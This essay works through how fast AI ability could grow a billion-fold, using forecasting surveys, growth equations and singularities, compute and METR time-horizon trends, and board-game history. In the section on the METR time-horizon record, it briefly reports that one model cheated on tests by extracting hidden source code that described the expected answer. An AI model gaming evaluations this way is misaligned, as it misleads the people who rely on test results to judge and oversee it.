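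The claim about motivated reasoning is easier to defend than the claim that people underestimate AI. People who predict a growth rate and then reject what follows from it are inconsistent whatever the true rate is. Showing that they underestimate AI requires a correct answer to compare their guesses with, and nobody has one for AI decades ahead. Meikle expected fast growth on the grounds that AI has progressed exponentially "in tandem with computing speed". Like Kurzweil, Meikle infers growth in intelligence from growth in computing, and an experiment on human judgment can't establish that inference.

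Meikle also gave an example of how badly intuition fails. Most people would choose a billion dollars over a penny doubled 64 times, but the article quotes him as saying that the penny becomes "more than 184 billion dollars". It actually becomes about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

One might expect professional or enthusiastic AI forecasters to do better. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked 421 people, mostly its own followers, to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and another forecasting group. The first five rows below are tests of AI systems.

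| What people forecast | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
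| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where there are two starting values, the second includes the results of o3, a model that OpenAI announced at the end of 2024.

The median forecaster was almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. This mixed record doesn't look like a general failure to appreciate rapid growth. Some errors had specific causes. For example, several people thought AI companies would hesitate to report high scores on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

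Test scores are a poor way to detect exponential growth bias because most of them stop at 100%. Revenue has no such ceiling, and forecasters underestimated it the most. But many of those who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple, rather than grow by a fixed amount each year. The $4.7 billion they started from was out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI put the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still well short of the outcome, so these forecasters also chose too small a growth factor. Revenue grew 4.8-fold.

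The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. That doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But many respondents wrote that they doubted AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI judged that they had been mistaken. It pointed to another study in which biology experts and forecasters with excellent records had drastically underestimated how much AI could help non-experts in this way.

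These forecasters were unusual because half of them expected that, by 2030, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That half had already accepted that progress might be very fast, but they forecast about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The forecasts also covered only one year, and linear and exponential forecasts can still be close together over that short a period.

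### What a bias can and cannot explain

The experiments on exponential growth bias show that people misjudge quantities that grow exponentially, which is a good reason to distrust a gut feeling that a billion-fold rise must take an immense time. But the experiments all start with a quantity that grows exponentially, either by the experimenters' design or because it comes from case counts that grew that way, so they can't show that intelligence grows exponentially too. Whether AI capability has done so up to now has to be judged from the record of AI.

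People can expect slow progress without having the bias. They might think that each improvement will require more resources than the last, or that data or electricity will run short. Answering these arguments requires checking how much each improvement takes and how much data and electricity will be available. Bengio based his doubts about "wildly" superhuman machines on an exponential wall, so he is very unlikely to have overlooked exponential growth.

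## How long does a billion-fold rise take under each law of growth?

Linear and exponential growth are two cases of the same equation, in which the speed of progress depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is ability as a multiple of human level, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k is the speed at human level, where A = 1. The growth exponent p, which some papers call r, determines how the speed changes as A rises. If p = 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. If p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If p = 2, doubling A quadruples the speed. A negative p means progress slows down as ability rises, which would happen if each discovery made the next one much harder to find. In AI research, p would depend on how much the work speeds up as machines improve and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

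To find the time a rise takes, Ord divides it into tiny steps. Each step takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that level, and the total is an integral:

time = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to the target

Here f(A) is the speed at level A. The formula works for any law in which the speed depends only on the level.

Suppose that ability starts at human level and at first rises by one human level a year, so that k = 1. The wait for a billion is then easy to work out:

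- With p = 0, the speed is always 1, which gives the familiar billion years.
- With p = 1/2, the speed is √A. The integral of 1/√A is 2√A, so the wait is 2 × (√10⁹ − 1), or about 63,000 years.
- With p = 1, the speed is A. The integral of 1/A is the natural logarithm, and ln(10⁹) is 20.7 years.
- With p = 2, the speed is A². The integral of 1/A² is −1/A, so the wait is 1 − 1/10⁹ years, which is a year less about three hundredths of a second.

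| p | First doubling | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18 months | 4 times as long | 5 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 0 (linear) | 12 months | twice as long | a billion years |
| 1/2 | 10 months | 1.4 times as long | 63,000 years |
| 1 (exponential) | 8 months | the same | 20.7 years |
| 3/2 | 7 months | 0.7 times as long | 2 years |
| 2 | 6 months | half as long | 1 year |

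Every row starts at the same speed, and the first doubling takes between 6 and 18 months. The enormous differences in the last column come from the later doublings. The thirtieth doubling takes eight months under exponential growth, the same as the first, but more than 500 million years under linear growth, because it requires adding more than 500 million human levels at one a year.

A different starting speed would multiply the time in every row by the same factor. If AI started out improving by one human level per century, the rise would take a century even with p = 2.

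Exponential growth is usually described by its doubling time rather than its starting speed. A billion-fold rise takes about thirty doublings, which is 60 years at two years each, 17 years at seven months, and 10 years at four months. Two years is the usual figure for Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the two shorter times, reporting that METR's time horizons have doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continued, AI could complete tasks a billion times as long in 10 to 17 years.

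### Reaching infinity by a fixed date

When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At p = 2, the doublings take half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth of a year and so on, so their total never exceeds one year. In the equation, intelligence therefore passes a billion, and every other finite level, before the year is over. This feature of the equation is called a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil instead uses "Singularity" to mean a period of history.

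*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes a formula for the date. For a quantity that starts at 1, it simplifies to:

date of singularity = 1 ÷ (k × (p − 1))

With k = 1, the singularity comes after one year if p = 2 and after two years if p = 3/2. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same pattern in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), where he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which puts the singularity at n years. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though Moravec was surprised that 2 was enough. With an exponent of 1.01, the singularity comes after a century.

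For a finite target such as a billion, however, it makes little difference whether p is just below or just above 1. With k = 1, the wait is 23.0 years at p = 0.99, 20.7 years at p = 1 and 18.7 years at p = 1.01, although only the equation with p = 1.01 ever reaches infinity. Larger differences in p matter a lot, and the wait is 69 years at p = 0.9 and about 310 years at p = 0.8.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity in this way. Solomonoff presented an early model with a singularity in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and commented that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. Ord quotes Kurzweil, who also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Exponential growth is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve, and Ord expects faster growth to run into limits too.

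He argues that a singular equation can still be useful, because it may describe a very large rise in ability before it fails. The size of that rise depends on when the equation fails. At p = 2, ability after t years is 1/(1 − t). One day before the singularity it is 365 times human level, so nearly all of the billion-fold rise happens in the last day. The one-year figure in the table therefore assumes that the equation holds until a fraction of a second before the singularity.

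Some measures could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. For example, a system's time horizon would be infinite if the system became perfectly reliable. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure. Early descriptions of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of their coordinates.

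### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Among power laws, growth is either exponential or slower, or it has a singularity. This is why Tadepalli, whose model of AI research uses power laws, can treat sustained acceleration and a finite-time singularity as the same event. Ord shows that they are different in general. His example is:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Growth under this law is doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but has no singularity.

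Such a law could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work. Ord later found that Kurzweil had already proposed the same law for the same reason. Kurzweil preferred it to powers above 1 because it avoids an infinity, and he thought doubly exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data.

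The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a quantity that starts at exactly 1 would never move under this law. Moravec's version avoids the problem by adding 1 to the logarithm:

dA/dt = A × (1 + log(A))

This gives the same starting speed as in the table, one human level a year. Ability after t years is e^(e^t − 1), which passes a billion after about 3.1 years. The doubling time falls from eight months at the start to about 12 days at a billion. It keeps falling, but too slowly for a singularity, because later doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. At p = 2, they shrink like 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, whose sum never exceeds 1.

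Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the singularity. Ord thought this kind of growth would be little more than a curiosity if improvements took effect instantly, but they don't.

### The time each round takes

All of these equations assume that an improvement in AI speeds up research the moment it happens. But people or AI systems have to design, train and test the better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time". Improving a scaffold, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks, may take seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. Replacing today's most advanced method of making chips could take decades.

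If the generation time never changes, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² human levels, as the p = 2 law would if the speed stayed constant for a year at a time. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, then passes a billion in the sixth year. Updating the speed only once a year lengthens the wait from one year to six. In the exponential case, the same change produces yearly doubling and lengthens the wait from 20.7 years to thirty.

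The doubling time in this example still shrinks towards zero, because each round multiplies ability by more than the last. Ord therefore warns against treating a shrinking doubling time as a sign of a singularity; only the generation time can show whether one is possible.

His theorem gives two conditions, and a singularity happens only if both hold:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
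2. The gains from all those rounds add up to infinity.

If the nth round takes 1/n years, the generation time shrinks too slowly for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. If it takes 1/n² years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 1.64 years. The second condition, that intelligence grows without limit, is much easier to meet. Adding one human level in each round is enough, and so is adding 1/n of a level in the nth round.

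Ord illustrates the difference with two extreme processes. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth round takes 1/n years, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n, but takes 1/n^1.01 years, so there is a singularity. If both start at human level and the first round takes a year, the first process passes a billion in its fourth round, after about two years, while the second takes about a century. Whether an equation has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how soon it reaches a billion.

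### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described what might happen if AI systems did the research that makes computers better. Ord tells a simplified version. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. For thirty doublings the total is:

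2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 × (1 − 1/2³⁰) years

A billion-fold rise would then take about a tenth of a second less than four years. The thirtieth doubling would take about a tenth of a second, and in that time the machines would have to develop, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

A more realistic version sets a minimum time for each doubling. If it is one month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the other twenty-five take a month each. That makes 71.5 months, or about six years. Other minimums give these totals:

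| Shortest possible doubling | Time for thirty doublings |
|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years |
| One month | 6 years |
| Three months | 10 years |
| One year | 31 years |
| Two years (no acceleration) | 60 years |

The minimum doubling time rules out a singularity, but a billion-fold rise can still come quickly. With a three-month minimum, most of the ten years pass after the acceleration has ended, when the machines are doubling every three months.

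Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar path. Growth would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as machines shortened each round, and settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off. This path assumes that each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the rounds reached their minimum length. At a rate of one human level a month, reaching a billion times human level would take about 83 million years.

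Solomonoff's own model also includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and let x be the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

In the first equation, spending enlarges the research community faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, a larger community lowers the cost of computing faster. Solomonoff chose the constant 0.1733 so that the original human community would halve the cost of computing every four years. R = 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to buy AI researchers equivalent to the whole human community.

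He calculated that the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years if R = 1, 11.11 years if R = 0.1, and 21.51 years if R = 0.01. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

Solomonoff considered R = 0.1 a realistic example, with spending of ten million dollars a year. He thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold, but he didn't predict a billion-fold rise in those 11 years. By his equations, the community reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the infinity. The rest of the billion-fold rise happens within those six weeks, where he expected the equations to fail.

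Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses a similar model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed grows with p = 2 and has a singularity.

Moravec considered this too optimistic, because a new discovery often makes an older one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. When computing power rose with the square of knowledge, growth still led to a singularity. When it rose only in direct proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. In a message quoted in Hanson (1999), *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power.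 He expected diminishing returns and growing difficulty in coordinating so many computers and people.

### Why past growth can't settle which law holds

Moravec also considered the case he found most realistic, in which people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. If V is the speed of computers, scaled so that they contribute as much as people when V = 1, the equation is:

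dV/dt = V + V²

The first term produces exponential growth. The second leads to a singularity, but it hardly matters while V is small. Suppose that human research alone would double computer speed every two years and that computers now contribute 1% as much as people. Over the next six years or so, their contribution grows to 10%, but the doubling time shortens only from 1.98 years to 1.82. With slightly noisy measurements, that would look like steady exponential growth. Less than seven years later, V becomes infinite under this equation.

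The opposite mistake is just as easy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, acknowledges that the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. An exponential fitted its data very well, and a straight line fitted poorly. But the paper concluded that without any sign of levelling off, it was essentially impossible to predict whether or when growth would level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data but accepted that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

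*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical analysis, compared four kinds of growth and found that they fitted the recent data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If time horizons keep growing exponentially, then around the middle of 2032 AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take a person 125 years. A steadily accelerating curve reached that level at the end of 2029, and an S-curve almost never reached it. The analysis also tried an equation with a singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity barely moved from what the author had assumed before looking at the data. Another writer had claimed in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* that METR's results pointed to a singularity, but later acknowledged a big error in the analysis.

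More data would narrow the range of plausible forecasts, but Ord argues that no finite stretch of growth can establish whether a singularity lies ahead. The answer depends on the whole curve, including levels no machine has reached, where slow growth could speed up or fast growth could stop. Even growth rates of 10%, 20%, then 30% a month needn't lead to a singularity. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month, ability would still be finite on every date, although it would pass a billion times its starting level in the 26th month.

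Ord still counts measurements as evidence. Finding that doubling a system's ability more than doubles the speed of progress would make an explosion more likely, though it couldn't confirm one. He also recommends tracking how this relationship changes and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

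## How long have large gains in computing and machine skill taken so far?

The amount of computing used to train the largest AI systems grew by a factor of a billion in about 13 years. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in deep learning, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train in 2012. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

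The AlexNet figure is easy to check. The researchers ran 1.2 million images through the program about 90 times. Each time, an image took roughly 1.5 billion operations to process and about 3 billion more to learn from. The total is about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The Grok 4 figure is less certain, because AI companies seldom publish such numbers and outsiders have to infer them. For example, Epoch AI used a comment about the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model to estimate that training it took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range. But if the Grok 4 estimate is three times too high, the billion-fold rise comes only about eight months later, because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That is also the average pace between AlexNet and Grok 4.

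### Better chips or more money?

Most of the growth came from spending. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each of which cost about $500 and could do at most 1.6 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when xAI was building its data centre, cost about $30,000 and could do about 990 trillion, at lower precision. The newer chip was about 600 times as fast but 60 times as expensive, so a dollar bought about ten times as much computing. The remaining factor of a hundred million came from buying and running more hardware.

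Better value for money accounts for three or four of the thirty doublings, and higher spending accounts for the rest. This rough calculation assumes that xAI used only H100s and kept them as busy as the Toronto researchers kept their graphics cards. But an error of a factor of two or three would move only one or two doublings from one cause to the other.

Spending can't grow that much again. Training Grok 4 probably cost several hundred million dollars. A hundred million times that amount would be hundreds of times the world's yearly economic output. A second billion-fold rise would have to rely much more on cheaper computing.

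The record for the price of computing is much longer. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines with people calculating by hand and found that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, while computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Someone extrapolating the old rate in 1940 would have expected a billion-fold rise to take 900 years, but at the new rate it took 47.

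Kurzweil's timetable depends on the pace of improvement continuing to increase, to a doubling every five or six months, but so far it has slowed. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* estimates from Nordhaus's data that computing improved tenfold every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or doubled about every 14 months. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Epoch AI has estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by around 30% a year, or doubles every two years and eight months.

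At that rate, Kurzweil's timetable is decades too early. At the H100's price, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second in 2023. His timetable requires 10¹⁷ by the early 2030s, but a rise of that size, about 3,000-fold, would take until about 2053. He expected a further billion-fold rise, to 10²⁶, by the mid-2040s, and that would take until about 2130. Consumer graphics cards give perhaps three times as much computing per dollar, which would make both dates four years earlier. Training compute has doubled about every five months, but only because companies spent much more on it.

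### Doing more with each operation

Software improves too, so developers need less computing to get the same result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows almost threefold a year. A 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher went as high as sixtyfold a year.

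The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure comes from how well models predict text. Scher's measures how much less computing developers need to catch up with an earlier model's test scores. They can train on the earlier model's output, and they already know that the result is possible. Neither advantage helps as much with doing something no model has done before, so a catch-up rate probably overstates progress at the frontier.

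Software gains also depend on the size of the model. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of computing in large models and much less in small ones. So some of the gains that seem to come from better software also required more hardware.

| What grows | Rate | Time to grow a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, century before the Second World War | tenfold in a century | 900 years |
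| Computing per dollar, 1940–2001 | 55% a year | 47 years |
| AI chips' performance per dollar, recently | about 30% a year | 79 years |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | fivefold a year (range 4 to 6) | 13 years (12 to 15) |
| Software efficiency in matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | doubling every 16 months | 40 years |
| Software efficiency of language models, low estimate | threefold a year | 19 years |
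| Software efficiency when catching up, high estimate | sixtyfold a year | 5 years |

If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and rises by a factor of a billion in less than eight years. Using the sixtyfold figure for software efficiency would shorten that to under four years, but it would combine the leading developers' growth in compute with the efficiency gains of developers who are catching up.

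### The record of time horizons

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do rather than what goes into them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it estimates them. An AI system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

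Lee (2026) gives the main steps in the series in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The horizon rose to four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 200 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. A billion-fold rise would take about 16 years at the slower rate and a little over seven at the faster one.

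By then the best systems were close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR had expanded it from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended, so METR's interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the most its tests could reliably measure.

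Cheating also complicated measurement. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 4,800-fold since GPT-3.5, which METR's data date to March 2022.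 That is about 12 doublings in four and a half years. Another 18 doublings would bring the total growth to a factor of a billion, and at 3.6 months each they would take less than five and a half years. AI systems could then complete tasks that take one person about 4,000 years.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would hardly affect the estimated time to a billionfold gain, because it would change the starting and target horizons by the same factor. An error that grew with task length would matter more. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the longest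 tasks would appear to take less time than an ordinary professional would need. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

The recent pace may also be temporary. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow down in 2026 or 2027. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could increase this spending much faster than their total budget while it was a small share, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large one. The November figures show no slowdown yet. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her January forecasts of software engineering ability for the whole of 2026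 already looked much too conservative a month later.

### Has the curve started to flatten?

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in time horizons might already be slowing down. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. On that curve, growth starts to slow after 6 June 2025. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

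That comparison favours the S-curve because it has an extra adjustable number and because the researchers fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes makes the fit depend mostly on the last few models, because the early models' horizons were only seconds or minutes long. METR objects to S-curves because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

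Later results show that the forecast S-curve levels off far too early. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point and had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the test METR used at the time, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's enlarged test gave GPT-5 a longer horizon, which would raise the ceiling to perhaps six or seven hours. The result for Opus 4.6 is inconclusive because its interval starts at 5 hours. But Mythos Preview was well above the ceiling by May, and the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about six times as high.

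The paper's second model is harder to refute. It treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, which means working through a problem step by step before answering. The first curve has its turning point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, so ability could keep rising for some time before levelling off. On this view, the apparent exponential is a series of S-curves and continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. The researchers presented their work as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than as a forecast, and the new results don't remove that concern.

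### Test tasks and real work

Longer horizons on METR's tests don't necessarily mean that AI systems can do equally long tasks at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program can score every task, that few tasks penalise mistakes, and that none requires working with anyone else. He also criticises the human completion times for coming from a small, unrepresentative group.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents succeed at tasks in real research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so by October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

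Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 15 minutes in October. Both are far below a working week, but the horizon doubled about every five months. At that rate, a billion-fold rise would take 12 to 13 years. The estimate is rough because it uses only two points for each date.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks instead at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts it at nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted. A constant gap of that size would matter little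 over thirty doublings, since it amounts to about five doublings, or less than two years at the recent pace.

Both results can be right. Extending OpenAI's curve to 80% reliability gives a horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones, so the doubling time depends on how reliable the work has to be.

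Progress also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar contrast in METR's November results. Time horizons kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests that models designed to be useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

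### How fast did machines pass people at chess and Go?

In board games such as chess, machines have gone from beginner to far beyond the best human players. Chess programs were playing full games by the late 1950s. In 1967, MIT's Mac Hack played in human tournaments at the level of a modest club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary computer.

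A Go program beat a human beginner in 1968, but 40 years later the best programs still needed a large handicap to beat professionals. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. AI Impacts estimated that going from beginner to superhuman play took about half a century for chess and three decades for Go.

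After passing the best humans, programs for the two games improved at very different speeds. The leading chess engines now have ratings of around 3,600, about 800 points above the best players in 1997. Under the Elo formula, that gain multiplies the odds of winning by about a hundred, and it took almost thirty years. At that pace, multiplying the odds by a billion would require a gain of 3,600 points and take about 130 years. The comparison is loose, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and games between the strongest ones usually end in a draw. Progress doesn't seem to have sped up after 1997, since programs gained about 1,300 points in the thirty years between Mac Hack, which had a rating of around 1,500, and Deep Blue's victory.

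Go programs improved much faster. In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind rated that older version 3,739 and the final AlphaGo Zero 5,185. The 1,446-point gain is about 12 doublings of the odds of winning in 19 months, and a billion-fold improvement would take about four years at the same pace. A new method produced the jump, so there is no reason to expect that pace to continue.

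Chess engines became much more efficient. In 1997, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on a specially built machine. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Strong play therefore took about 10,000 times less searching after 12 years. At that rate, a billionfold reduction would take about 27 years.

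These games don't show that progress speeds up after machines pass human level. Chess engines don't design better chess engines, so their programmers got no new help once the engines could beat Kasparov.

### Didn't evolution need billions of years?

Another reason to expect a long wait is that life began more than 3.5 billion years ago and took almost all of that time to produce human intelligence. Reaching a billion times that level might seem to require much longer.

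But intelligence didn't grow at a steady rate. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, in the last 0.2% of the history of life. If intelligence had risen in a straight line, their last common ancestor would have had 99.8% of human intelligence. Brains in the human line have since grown to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, mostly in the last three million years. Agriculture, writing and computers all came in about the last 12,000 years, too short a time for brains to have changed much.

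How long evolution took is a poor guide to how long engineers will take. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce. A larger brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, so intelligence grew only where its benefits outweighed those drawbacks. Evolution also works through small inherited changes, and at 25 years per generation, six million years is only 240,000 generations. Engineers can aim directly at intelligence, test a change in days or months, and copy what works into every new system.

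The late spurt in human evolution doesn't show that AI will quickly surpass human level, either. It built on senses, memory and social behaviour that animals had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of the equivalent work AI developers have already done. Brains also stopped growing. People 300,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and most later progress came from accumulating knowledge and passing it on. Human evolution is also a biased sample, because only a species that became intelligent can ask how long it took.

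## Does a billion times more computing power give a billion times more intelligence?

Grok 4 took about a billion times as much computing power to train as AlexNet, but few people would call it a billion times as intelligent. This is the most serious objection to the exponential argument. If computing power grows exponentially while results improve slowly, a billion-fold rise in intelligence could still take a very long time.

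How long it would take depends on how ability responds to computing power. Suppose that computing power doubles every year:

| How ability depends on computing power | Computing power needed for a billion times the ability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 10⁹ times as much | 30 years |
| As its square root | 10¹⁸ times as much | 60 years |
| As its 0.05th power | 10¹⁸⁰ times as much | 600 years |
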